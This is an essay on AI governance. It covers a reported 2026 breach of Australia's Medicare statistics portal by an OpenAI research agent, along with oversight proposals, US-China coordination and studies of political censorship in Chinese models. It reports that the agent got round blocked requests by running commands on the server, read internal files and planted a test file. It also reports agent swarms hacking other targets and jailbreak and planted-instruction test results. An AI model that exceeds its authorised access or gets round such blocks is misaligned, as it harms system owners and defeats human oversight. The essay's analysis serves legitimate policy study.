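Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an American AI agent that no Australian had chosen to use breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account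 or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events and the official response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency that runs Medicare read the email the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

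Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach on 24 September, fourteen weeks after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

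The emails are also awkward for the Australian government, because they show that on 18 September the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Australians were relying on a foreign company and their own officials for news of the breach, and both had reasons to control when it came out.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.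 By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored training in real time, and that this had allowed it to report another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

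Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and demand documents, and parliament can punish a refusal as contempt. These powers are hard to use abroad. The committee could have summoned OpenAI's staff in Australia, but it had no practical way to bring Altman from California. Even in Australia, parliament can fine a corporation at most A$25,000 for contempt. OpenAI said it was spending more than A$700,000 a day on its review of possible incidents, so the maximum fine is less than it was spending on that review each hour.

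The committee also could not order OpenAI to pay compensation, retrain its agents or let Australian inspectors examine the unreleased model. It could ask questions, pass judgement and recommend laws. The hearing met most of Bovens's definition of accountability, but it could impose few consequences beyond embarrassment.

Those would have to come from the Australian government or the courts. The government set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation and looked into whether the breach was illegal. It also considered requiring companies to report AI incidents, a requirement OpenAI said it would welcome. A prosecution could be difficult, because hacking offences usually require a person to have intended the access, and OpenAI says nobody did. In late November the government released the emails after a senator requested them. It was also planning an AI safety law for 2027. If companies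 had been required to report incidents within days, the government would at least have learned of the August discovery a month earlier.

### Four responses compared

Owning a frontier model would not have protected Australia, because OpenAI's agent could have broken into the portal anyway. Some of the responses below would do more to secure access, and others to control conduct.

| Response | Cost | What citizens could contest | Adds a competitor? |
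|---|---|---|---|
| National or European developer | Hundreds of billions of euros | Training, rules and access, through their own institutions | Yes |
| Joint project of middle powers | Similar in total, but shared | The same decisions, through a body their government shares with others | Yes, but one instead of several |
| Adapting open-weight models | Far less | The behaviour of the local copy | Not at the frontier |
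| Control of markets or chipmaking equipment | Little public money, but a risk of retaliation | Foreign developers' terms and conduct, through their own government | No |

The Commission estimates that frontier capability in Europe would need hundreds of billions of euros, more than public budgets can provide. It cited funds of €200 million and €100 million as examples of its own contribution. Meta alone expected to spend about $125 billion on capital investment in 2026.

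*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* concentrates on data centres. It proposes that Europe commit €100 billion and attract €1.5 trillion of private investment to raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 15% by 2030. Europe would have to multiply its compute by about 3.4 times as much as the rest of the world does, because the ratio between them would have to rise from 5:95 to 15:85. If the rest of the world increased its compute tenfold by 2030, Europe would have to increase its own 34-fold. Schnitzer puts the extra power needed at 45 gigawatts, according to Trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*.

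*Ökonomen warnen vor Marginalisierung Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* reports that the strategy would use many of these data centres to host foreign models, in the hope of guaranteeing lasting access. Hosting alone would not have preserved access in June, because the American order applied to foreign users wherever they were, and Anthropic would have had to switch off Fable 5 in Frankfurt too. Europe would need a right to keep running the model after such an order, and neither Anthropic nor the American government has much reason to grant one. But if a developer depended on European data centres for a large part of its business, Europe could withhold that capacity in return.

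The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, warns that Europe's most serious dependencies may arrive as gifts, including investments in infrastructure and agreements on access to models, according to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*. Australia faces a milder version of this problem, since it wants American AI companies to invest there while it considers how strictly to regulate them.

Europeans could contest more of a European developer's decisions. A court in Paris could order it to produce documents, and the European Parliament could question its chief executive without relying on goodwill. The developer would still need American-designed chips, and ECFR's *Back to the future* raises concerns about this dependence. President Biden's worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to several EU members, including Poland.

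European models are six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, according to CFG's *The geopolitics of AGI*. A European developer that stayed that far behind would add little to the race, because the leaders would not fear losing to it. However, its users would still want the foreign models. If it caught up, it would be another competitor with a reason to hurry, which modestly raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. Countries that are behind may also be reluctant to slow down. When Amodei called for slower development in September, a spokesman for Germany's digital ministry rejected a halt in Europe as unworkable, although Amodei had not proposed one.

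Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's adviser on industrial AI, conceded in a blueprint delivered on 30 November that Europe cannot compete in developing the most advanced models, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Evropa ka 12-18 muaj kohë për mbetur në garë*. He recommends using AI in industries where Europe is already strong, such as manufacturing and health care. Snabe also chairs Siemens, which sells to both industries. His advice could make European companies more productive, but foreign developers would still choose the values of the most advanced models.

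A joint project would spread the cost among several middle powers, possibly including Canada, Japan and India. Its supporters often take as their model CERN, the European physics laboratory, which gives each member state one vote in its council. Under similar rules, citizens of a small country would have some say, though a very indirect one. Members would also disagree about values. India requires maps to show all of Kashmir as Indian territory, which other members would not accept as a neutral answer. Members could train one base model together and let each country do its own post-training, where developers make many such choices. Speed is a bigger problem. CFG's *AI preparedness* points out that physical infrastructure for digital sovereignty takes years to build. CERN needed about three years from its founding in 1954 to start its first accelerator, but Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18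 months.

Adapting an open-weight model is much quicker. In 2024 Taiwan's government-backed TAIDE project released a version of Meta's Llama 2 that it had trained further on text in traditional Chinese characters. The teacher in Taipei could complain about its wording to officials who answer to her and other voters, which she cannot do with ChatGPT. TAIDE's model was small, though, and experts advising the EU called models behind the frontier "an imperfect substitute", according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. Some of the original developer's choices may also survive retraining unnoticed. These limits may be acceptable for a school, but a cyber-defence agency would have more reason to want the best model available.

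The remaining option is to put pressure on the countries and companies that already lead. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* favours this over self-sufficiency. Euronews (2025) reports that the institute calls building domestic alternatives for every technology economically infeasible. One of the institute's largest donors is Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells cloud services in Europe, but the Commission's cost estimate supports the claim.

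Europe's best-known source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that makes all of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. So far the United States has used this leverage more than the EU has. The US pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end machines to China despite ASML's opposition, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026). If Europe used this leverage against the United States, the US could retaliate by restricting the supply of the machines' light source, which ASML makes in San Diego.

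The EU can also require developers to obey its laws in return for access to its 450 million consumers. The threat of exclusion is credible while customers can switch to a similar model. It is less credible if one model is much better than the rest, because excluding that model would deprive Europeans of the access their governments are trying to secure. But unlike a European model, market power could influence how foreign developers behave, including how soon they report a breach.

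Most countries have far less to bargain with. Kenya has no equivalent of ASML, and its market is much smaller than Europe's. It can adapt open models and bargain jointly with its neighbours, but beyond that it would depend on limits that bind the developers wherever they are.

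## The case for binding every developer by the same rules

A common rule could limit developers in both San Francisco and Hangzhou, which Kenya cannot achieve by bargaining. Supporters of such rules think a developer's location matters less than whether someone outside the company can stop it, and that caution by one company or country achieves little while the others carry on. Kenyans would benefit from any safety the rule brought, even if they had no part in writing it.

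### Who can say no

The most general version of this position comes from Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*. They define control as something that identifiable people have. Those people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put three questions to every developer, in the same words in California and in Beijing:

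1. Who inside the organisation can refuse, and who is responsible if the work goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens if AI builds new AI too fast for people to check it?

The first is about the power to halt a training run, a release or a running agent, even if competitors continue. Someone who can only recommend a delay does not have this power. The second is about outsiders. They can ask, warn or publish, but at most developers they cannot stop anything.

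The third is about time. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and its only review team needs six months per model. After two years it has built six models and reviewed only three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They want developers to publish how long building and checking take, and to say in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. They don't claim that checking must always be faster than training, and a quick review can still be bad. But delays in understanding do happen. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, and the company grasped its significance only after an audit in July.

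An answer to any of the questions must contain four things:

- a named person with authority over the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that somebody has used, or tested in front of independent observers, or else an admission that nobody has done either

"Our safety committee can delay any launch" would fail on all four counts.

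These requirements would expose many empty promises, but a developer could meet them without being accountable to the public. A Chinese company could meet them by pointing to an official at the Cyberspace Administration, with dates and figures for the services that official had ordered offline. The same official could halt a model for calling Taiwan a country. The requirements are a good test of whether anybody can stop a system, but they reveal little about whether citizens can contest its values, so someone who cares mostly about values still has reason to care where the developer is.

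In June the US government made Anthropic suspend two models, a partial exception to the claim that outsiders cannot stop anything. But its letter gave no details of the security concern, so other developers could not learn from it what would trigger another order.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to begin by publishing their answers, which one company can do alone because it need not slow down or reveal anything about its models' capabilities. Developers would then sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop specified actions. As in many treaties, this power would take effect only after a set number had signed, so the first to sign would not be bound alone. That protection matters because in Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves only about 27% of what a common rule would. Legislation would have to deal with companies that refuse to sign or move the work abroad.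 Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Asking for a slower pace

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, called on the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research by coordinating with other countries. IFP, a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, reports that over 1,300 people who worked at frontier developers supported the call. Having the capacity to slow this research doesn't mean slowing it now, so people who disagree about when to slow down could still all want the capacity.

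Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind and wanting to slow down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

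He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

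1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety commitments.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

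Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The other two depend on it, since no company will keep to a slow pace for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and letting evaluators in burdens a company far less than accepting a limit on its pace of development.

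According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei accepts that the perceived need to stay ahead of China also limits the plan by restricting how far democracies can slow down, and he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. He would still protect the lead with chip controls and measures against copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

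This is a large concession, because if the American lead is about seven months and China keeps its usual pace, delaying American progress by a year would leave the United States five months behind. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, so either the lead has to grow a great deal first or China has to slow down too. China might slow a little without any agreement, because developers that learn by copying American models would have less to copy, but it would be risky to count on that being enough.

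Most of the rules that safety campaigners have asked for would slow AI development much less than a year's delay would. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that these rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, and that the United States starts with about ten times China's compute. It adds that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one. PauseAI, for example, asks for a treaty that China would also sign. The worry about losing to China is therefore a weak objection to compulsory testing but a strong one to a speed limit that binds only Americans. Its strength against a mutual limit depends on whether each side could catch the other cheating.

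In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) listed five elements a law might contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself), and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though he thinks its lead lets it do more to improve its rivals' safety practices.

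The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is unconvinced by that trade, arguing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, as he believes, raising other companies to them does little to make up for a faster race. But he notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would cancel a wide range of state AI laws. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to replace several strict rules with one weak national rule.

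### Agreements between competitors

Companies that took Amodei's second step by themselves might break the law. The idea of slowing down together is older than his essay. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause the relevant work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. All would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. For example, if Google found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen, OpenAI would stop similar work before it made the same discovery.

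A competition lawyer might see an agreement among several companies to hold back their products as a restriction on output. Felstead (2025) discusses this concern in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, along with price fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging commercially sensitive information. American courts condemn some such agreements without hearing any justification for them.

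Good motives may not protect AI developers from antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it was an argument against competition itself. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

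Other kinds of cooperation should be easier to defend, because companies can test each other's models or tell each other about accidents without selling less of anything. But Felstead argues that the risk of a lawsuit can deter even lawful cooperation. The competition agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, leaving companies with less guidance. Felstead suggests new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing.

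A legal exemption could cover a pause and the evidence for it, but not prices or customers. Having the government impose the pause would be safer still. Alaga and Schuett also considered this version, in which the law would require developers to run the tests and stop if a model failed.

### The White House Accord

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement with no speed limit. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it created no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

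- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

According to the accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. None of the four layers limits how quickly a company may train its next model.

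Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to set standards. A company could therefore choose its own auditor and help set the standards it is judged by. Before the signing, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. One can accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still want someone outside the industry to write the rules.

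On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and they aim to have convened their board committees.

The Accord now has dates, one of the four things Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. It still lacks named decision-makers, a published measure of whether a challenge ever changes a decision, and a tested stop. Suppose an auditor starts work in January and finds that a model in training keeps breaking into other companies' computers. The auditor can tell the board committee, which should ensure that the company deals with it. But if the committee prefers to keep training, the Accord gives the auditor no power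 to overrule it. A determined board could still do a lot with a frank report, though OpenAI's board lost when it tried to remove Altman in 2023.

This administration seems unlikely to impose stronger limits soon. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report on the December meeting from iDNES.cz, says the force's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead, and that Trump maintains nobody can put the brakes on AI.

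### What China would agree to

Chinese officials have their own reasons to distrust a limit on the pace of AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The charge is partly propaganda, but Amodei does want China to cooperate on safety while America restricts China's access to chips.

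Who gains from a common rule would depend on its design. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries agree to work at half speed. China would then need 14 months to reach America's present level, so the lead, measured in time, would double. If both countries agreed not to go beyond America's present level, China could catch up in seven months and the lead would disappear. Washington would therefore prefer the slowdown and Beijing would prefer the cap. A negotiated rule would probably have to combine the two or offer China something else, such as more chips.

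The two governments are nowhere near negotiating that. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are much the same, except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

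Shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again on 18 and 19 November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that it was still unclear what would count as an incident or who would answer the call. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but said Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. This offers some support for Anthropic's claim that a lead helps diplomacy, though it doesn't explain Beijing's willingness to talk. Trump and Xi have since discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are needed, according to iDNES.cz.

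If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a hotline could prevent a disaster by letting Beijing find out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But a hotline would not slow AI development. IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, so that a treaty is possible if both governments later want one.

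Verification would be hard. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect missile sites. AI training is harder to inspect than missiles because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next, so an inspector has to know how the chips have been used.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether it produced the same fingerprints. They would not need to examine every chip, because if a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a random sample of 300 would include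 at least one chip from that run about 95% of the time.

The sample only works if the inspectors know about all the chips. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100s. A country could train a frontier model on fewer chips than that without inspectors knowing. Better algorithms would make detection even harder by reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Evaluators inside the companies could see much of what chip inspections miss, but it is hard to imagine Beijing letting Americans work inside DeepSeek, or Washington letting Chinese evaluators into OpenAI.

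### One project instead of several

If rivals cannot trust each other to slow down, a government could merge them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would and should develop superintelligence through a government-led project. He thought start-ups could not keep its secrets from Chinese spies, and that a technology with such military power belonged under an established chain of command. A single American project could slow down for safety without being overtaken by a domestic rival.

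Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examined the idea of merging Western AGI projects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought. They found it unclear whether merging would reduce racing overall, because it would end competition among Western companies but might intensify competition with China. They were also unsure about security, since a government can protect secrets better than a start-up can, but a single national project would be a more tempting target. They were most confident that merging would concentrate power, and for that reason they tentatively concluded that it was a bad idea.

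Merging the American companies might not be enough, since in Gan's main case a race between even two developers is more likely than not to end in catastrophe. A merger would leave an American and a Chinese project, each with more reason to fear the other's victory than Google has to fear OpenAI's. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such enmity leads developers to take fewer precautions. A visible government project could also persuade Beijing that the race it had heard about was real.

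Having several developers provides checks that a merger would remove. A researcher can ask Claude and ChatGPT the same question about Taiwan, and if the answers differ, she knows that somebody made a choice. An engineer who thinks her employer is reckless can resign and work for a competitor. Hugging Face could turn to GLM when Claude's guardrails got in the way of analysing an attack.

A government that ran the only project would also be poorly placed to check it independently. Legislators and judges could still block its decisions if they knew enough about it, but secrecy is one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting such a project. For citizens who want to contest a model's values, several companies under one law seem clearly better than one project run by the government that would otherwise enforce that law.

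An international project could remove the race between countries too. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Member states would jointly support the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. If it included both the United States and China, neither would have to fear that the other would develop advanced AI first, and smaller countries could share in the benefits and have a say in the decisions.

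But a moratorium needs at least as much verification as a speed limit. A secret project could overtake the cautious official one and face no other competitor. The members would also have to decide who could stop the consortium. If each state had a veto, China could block an answer about Taiwan that Americans considered accurate, and the United States could block one that China demanded. If a majority could decide, the outvoted states would have no other frontier model to use.

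## Do a model's values follow its developer's country?

Researchers have been testing for several years whether a model's values follow its developer's country, and their results depend heavily on the subject. Chinese and American models handle Chinese politics very differently, but they are hard to tell apart on everyday moral questions, such as whether divorce can be justified. The American and Chinese governments both expect a model's builders to shape its answers, which is why they would argue over Taiwan in a joint project. People who want democracies to lead in AI and Europeans who want their own models expect the same.

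In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues make the broadest claim of a national difference. They asked models to describe prominent and controversial people from recent history, in English and in Chinese, and measured how favourable each description was. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts. But a single model could judge the same person differently in the two languages, and Western models disagreed with one another about subjects such as inclusion and inequality. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence published a later version. Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, summarises the work as showing that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. Company and country are different explanations,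 and if the company matters more, knowing that a developer is American tells us little about its model.

### Questions about Chinese politics

The evidence for a national difference is strongest on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Its 145 questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu asked nearly every model the full set of questions 100 times.

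BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had error rates no worse than the American models'. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao.

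Chinese models could do badly on these questions for reasons other than censorship, such as weaker engineering or a different mix of training text. Pan and Xu therefore looked separately at 30 questions on subjects that people in China can discuss fairly openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those questions, but weaker engineering should have hurt performance on every subject. Pan and Xu also compared answers to their questions in Chinese and English. The models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if censorship had kept material out of their Chinese training text, but the language made much less difference than the developer's country did.

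Most of these models are now very old. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and the newest on each side are the DeepSeek model and GPT-4o that Pan and Xu tested in 2025.

How much a Chinese model holds back also depends on the wording of the question. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment in Chinese on 646 topics that the authorities had censored (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). It returned an error or a blank for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), it discussed the topic in its preliminary reasoning but used none of the topic's key words in its answer. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the September 11 attacks. DeepSeek refused much less often here than in Pan and Xu's test, possibly because an invitation to comment on a social issue is easier to answer blandly than a direct question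 about a dissident. Qiu and colleagues tested no American model, so we can't tell from their figures how much of this behaviour is peculiar to China.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. A ratio like this can make a small difference look large, such as 4% against 1%. The Commerce Department also promotes American AI, though CAISI's finding agrees with the academic evidence.

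CAISI reported a larger difference in how the models handled malicious requests. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were processing. These results are very important to anyone deploying the model, but they are poor evidence about Chinese values. The Chinese government does not want its companies' models to help criminals either, and a developer in any country that spends little on safety testing would produce the same result. DeepSeek has since replaced these models.

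### The same request in two countries

Overall refusal rates can mislead, because a model that refuses many political requests may be cautious on every topic. Suppose one model refuses 60% of political requests and another refuses 10%. If the first also refuses 60% of requests about fireworks, its political refusals aren't evidence of its political values.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) with four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash). The Chinese models refused more than the American ones, and the gap was 18 percentage points wider for harmful political requests than for other requests of similar severity. This is weak evidence of political censorship, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce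 a difference at least that large. The difference also vanishes without GPT-4o and Gemini, the most permissive American models.

So they changed the request instead of the model. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then made copies that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One copy might mention Beijing and Shanghai, another Washington and Atlanta, and a third two invented towns. A timid model should refuse all three about equally often, because it is the same model facing the same task. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

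| | Set in China | Set in a democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi provided a detailed plan when asked for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution cannot explain a gap of 62 points between two versions of the same request. A reaction to place names cannot explain it either, since the Chinese models treated invented towns much like foreign ones.

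The other part of the experiment varied the activity. Some requests only expressed an opinion, while others asked for help in organising people, and each kind came in versions that supported and opposed the government. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all the settings:

| | Expressing an opinion | Organising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
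| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The Chinese models refused to help organise pro-government rallies more often than they refused to write criticism. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. Crowds can threaten a government whatever their original purpose. Asking for help organising a matched activity with no political content raised refusals by only 8 points, so the Chinese models were reacting mostly to the politics rather than the organising.

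However, the models also refused 42% of requests to express criticism without organising anyone, more than this account of Chinese censorship would predict. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, the three that completed the task correctly classified such criticism as harmless in this sense 95% of the time. A developer that is penalised for letting too much through, but not for blocking too much, has good reason to ignore the distinction between criticism and organising.

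This is the best evidence that Chinese models reflect something specific to the Chinese state, but it doesn't show that regulation is the cause. Liu and colleagues could randomly assign cities to requests, but not Chinese or American law to developers. Chinese companies also differ from American ones in their training text, staff and customers. State media in the training text could teach a model to avoid the subject, or training against other kinds of harm could affect how it handles political requests. The researchers cannot separate these possible causes from companies' efforts to comply with vague rules.

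The American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China, although no Chinese regulator has to approve GPT-5.5. They may have learned that organising a petition in Beijing is dangerous for the organiser, so a refusal could be a clumsy way of protecting the user. This might also explain some of the Chinese models' refusals, but their gap was nearly three times as large, so most of it needs another explanation.

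Pan and Xu offer weak evidence that the law matters. The version of ChatGLM they tested predated China's 2023 rules for generative AI, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. But ChatGLM also has academic origins, which might explain the difference just as well. A more convincing test would compare one Chinese company's models from shortly before and after a rule change.

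The American row also supports the case for democratic leadership. The American models refused none of the requests set in a democracy, including those set in Washington and Atlanta, so they did not shield their own government from citizens who wanted to organise against it. They may have other American sensitivities, which this experiment was not designed to find.

### From refusal to reframing

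Evasive answers are harder to notice than refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about elsewhere shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models became more evasive. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would make the models seem much more helpful in Chinese than they were.

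Yang, Liu and colleagues think newer Chinese models increasingly answer smoothly in the government's terms where older ones refused (*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, 2026). They tested nine small open-weight models that can interpret pictures, seven of them Chinese, one French and one American. Most of the 21,708 trials involved politically sensitive photographs. One answer described a column of tanks on the avenue through central Beijing as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Another called the Republic of China flag, which Taiwan's government flies, a flag of "Taiwan Province".

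Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Refused | Used the government's framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

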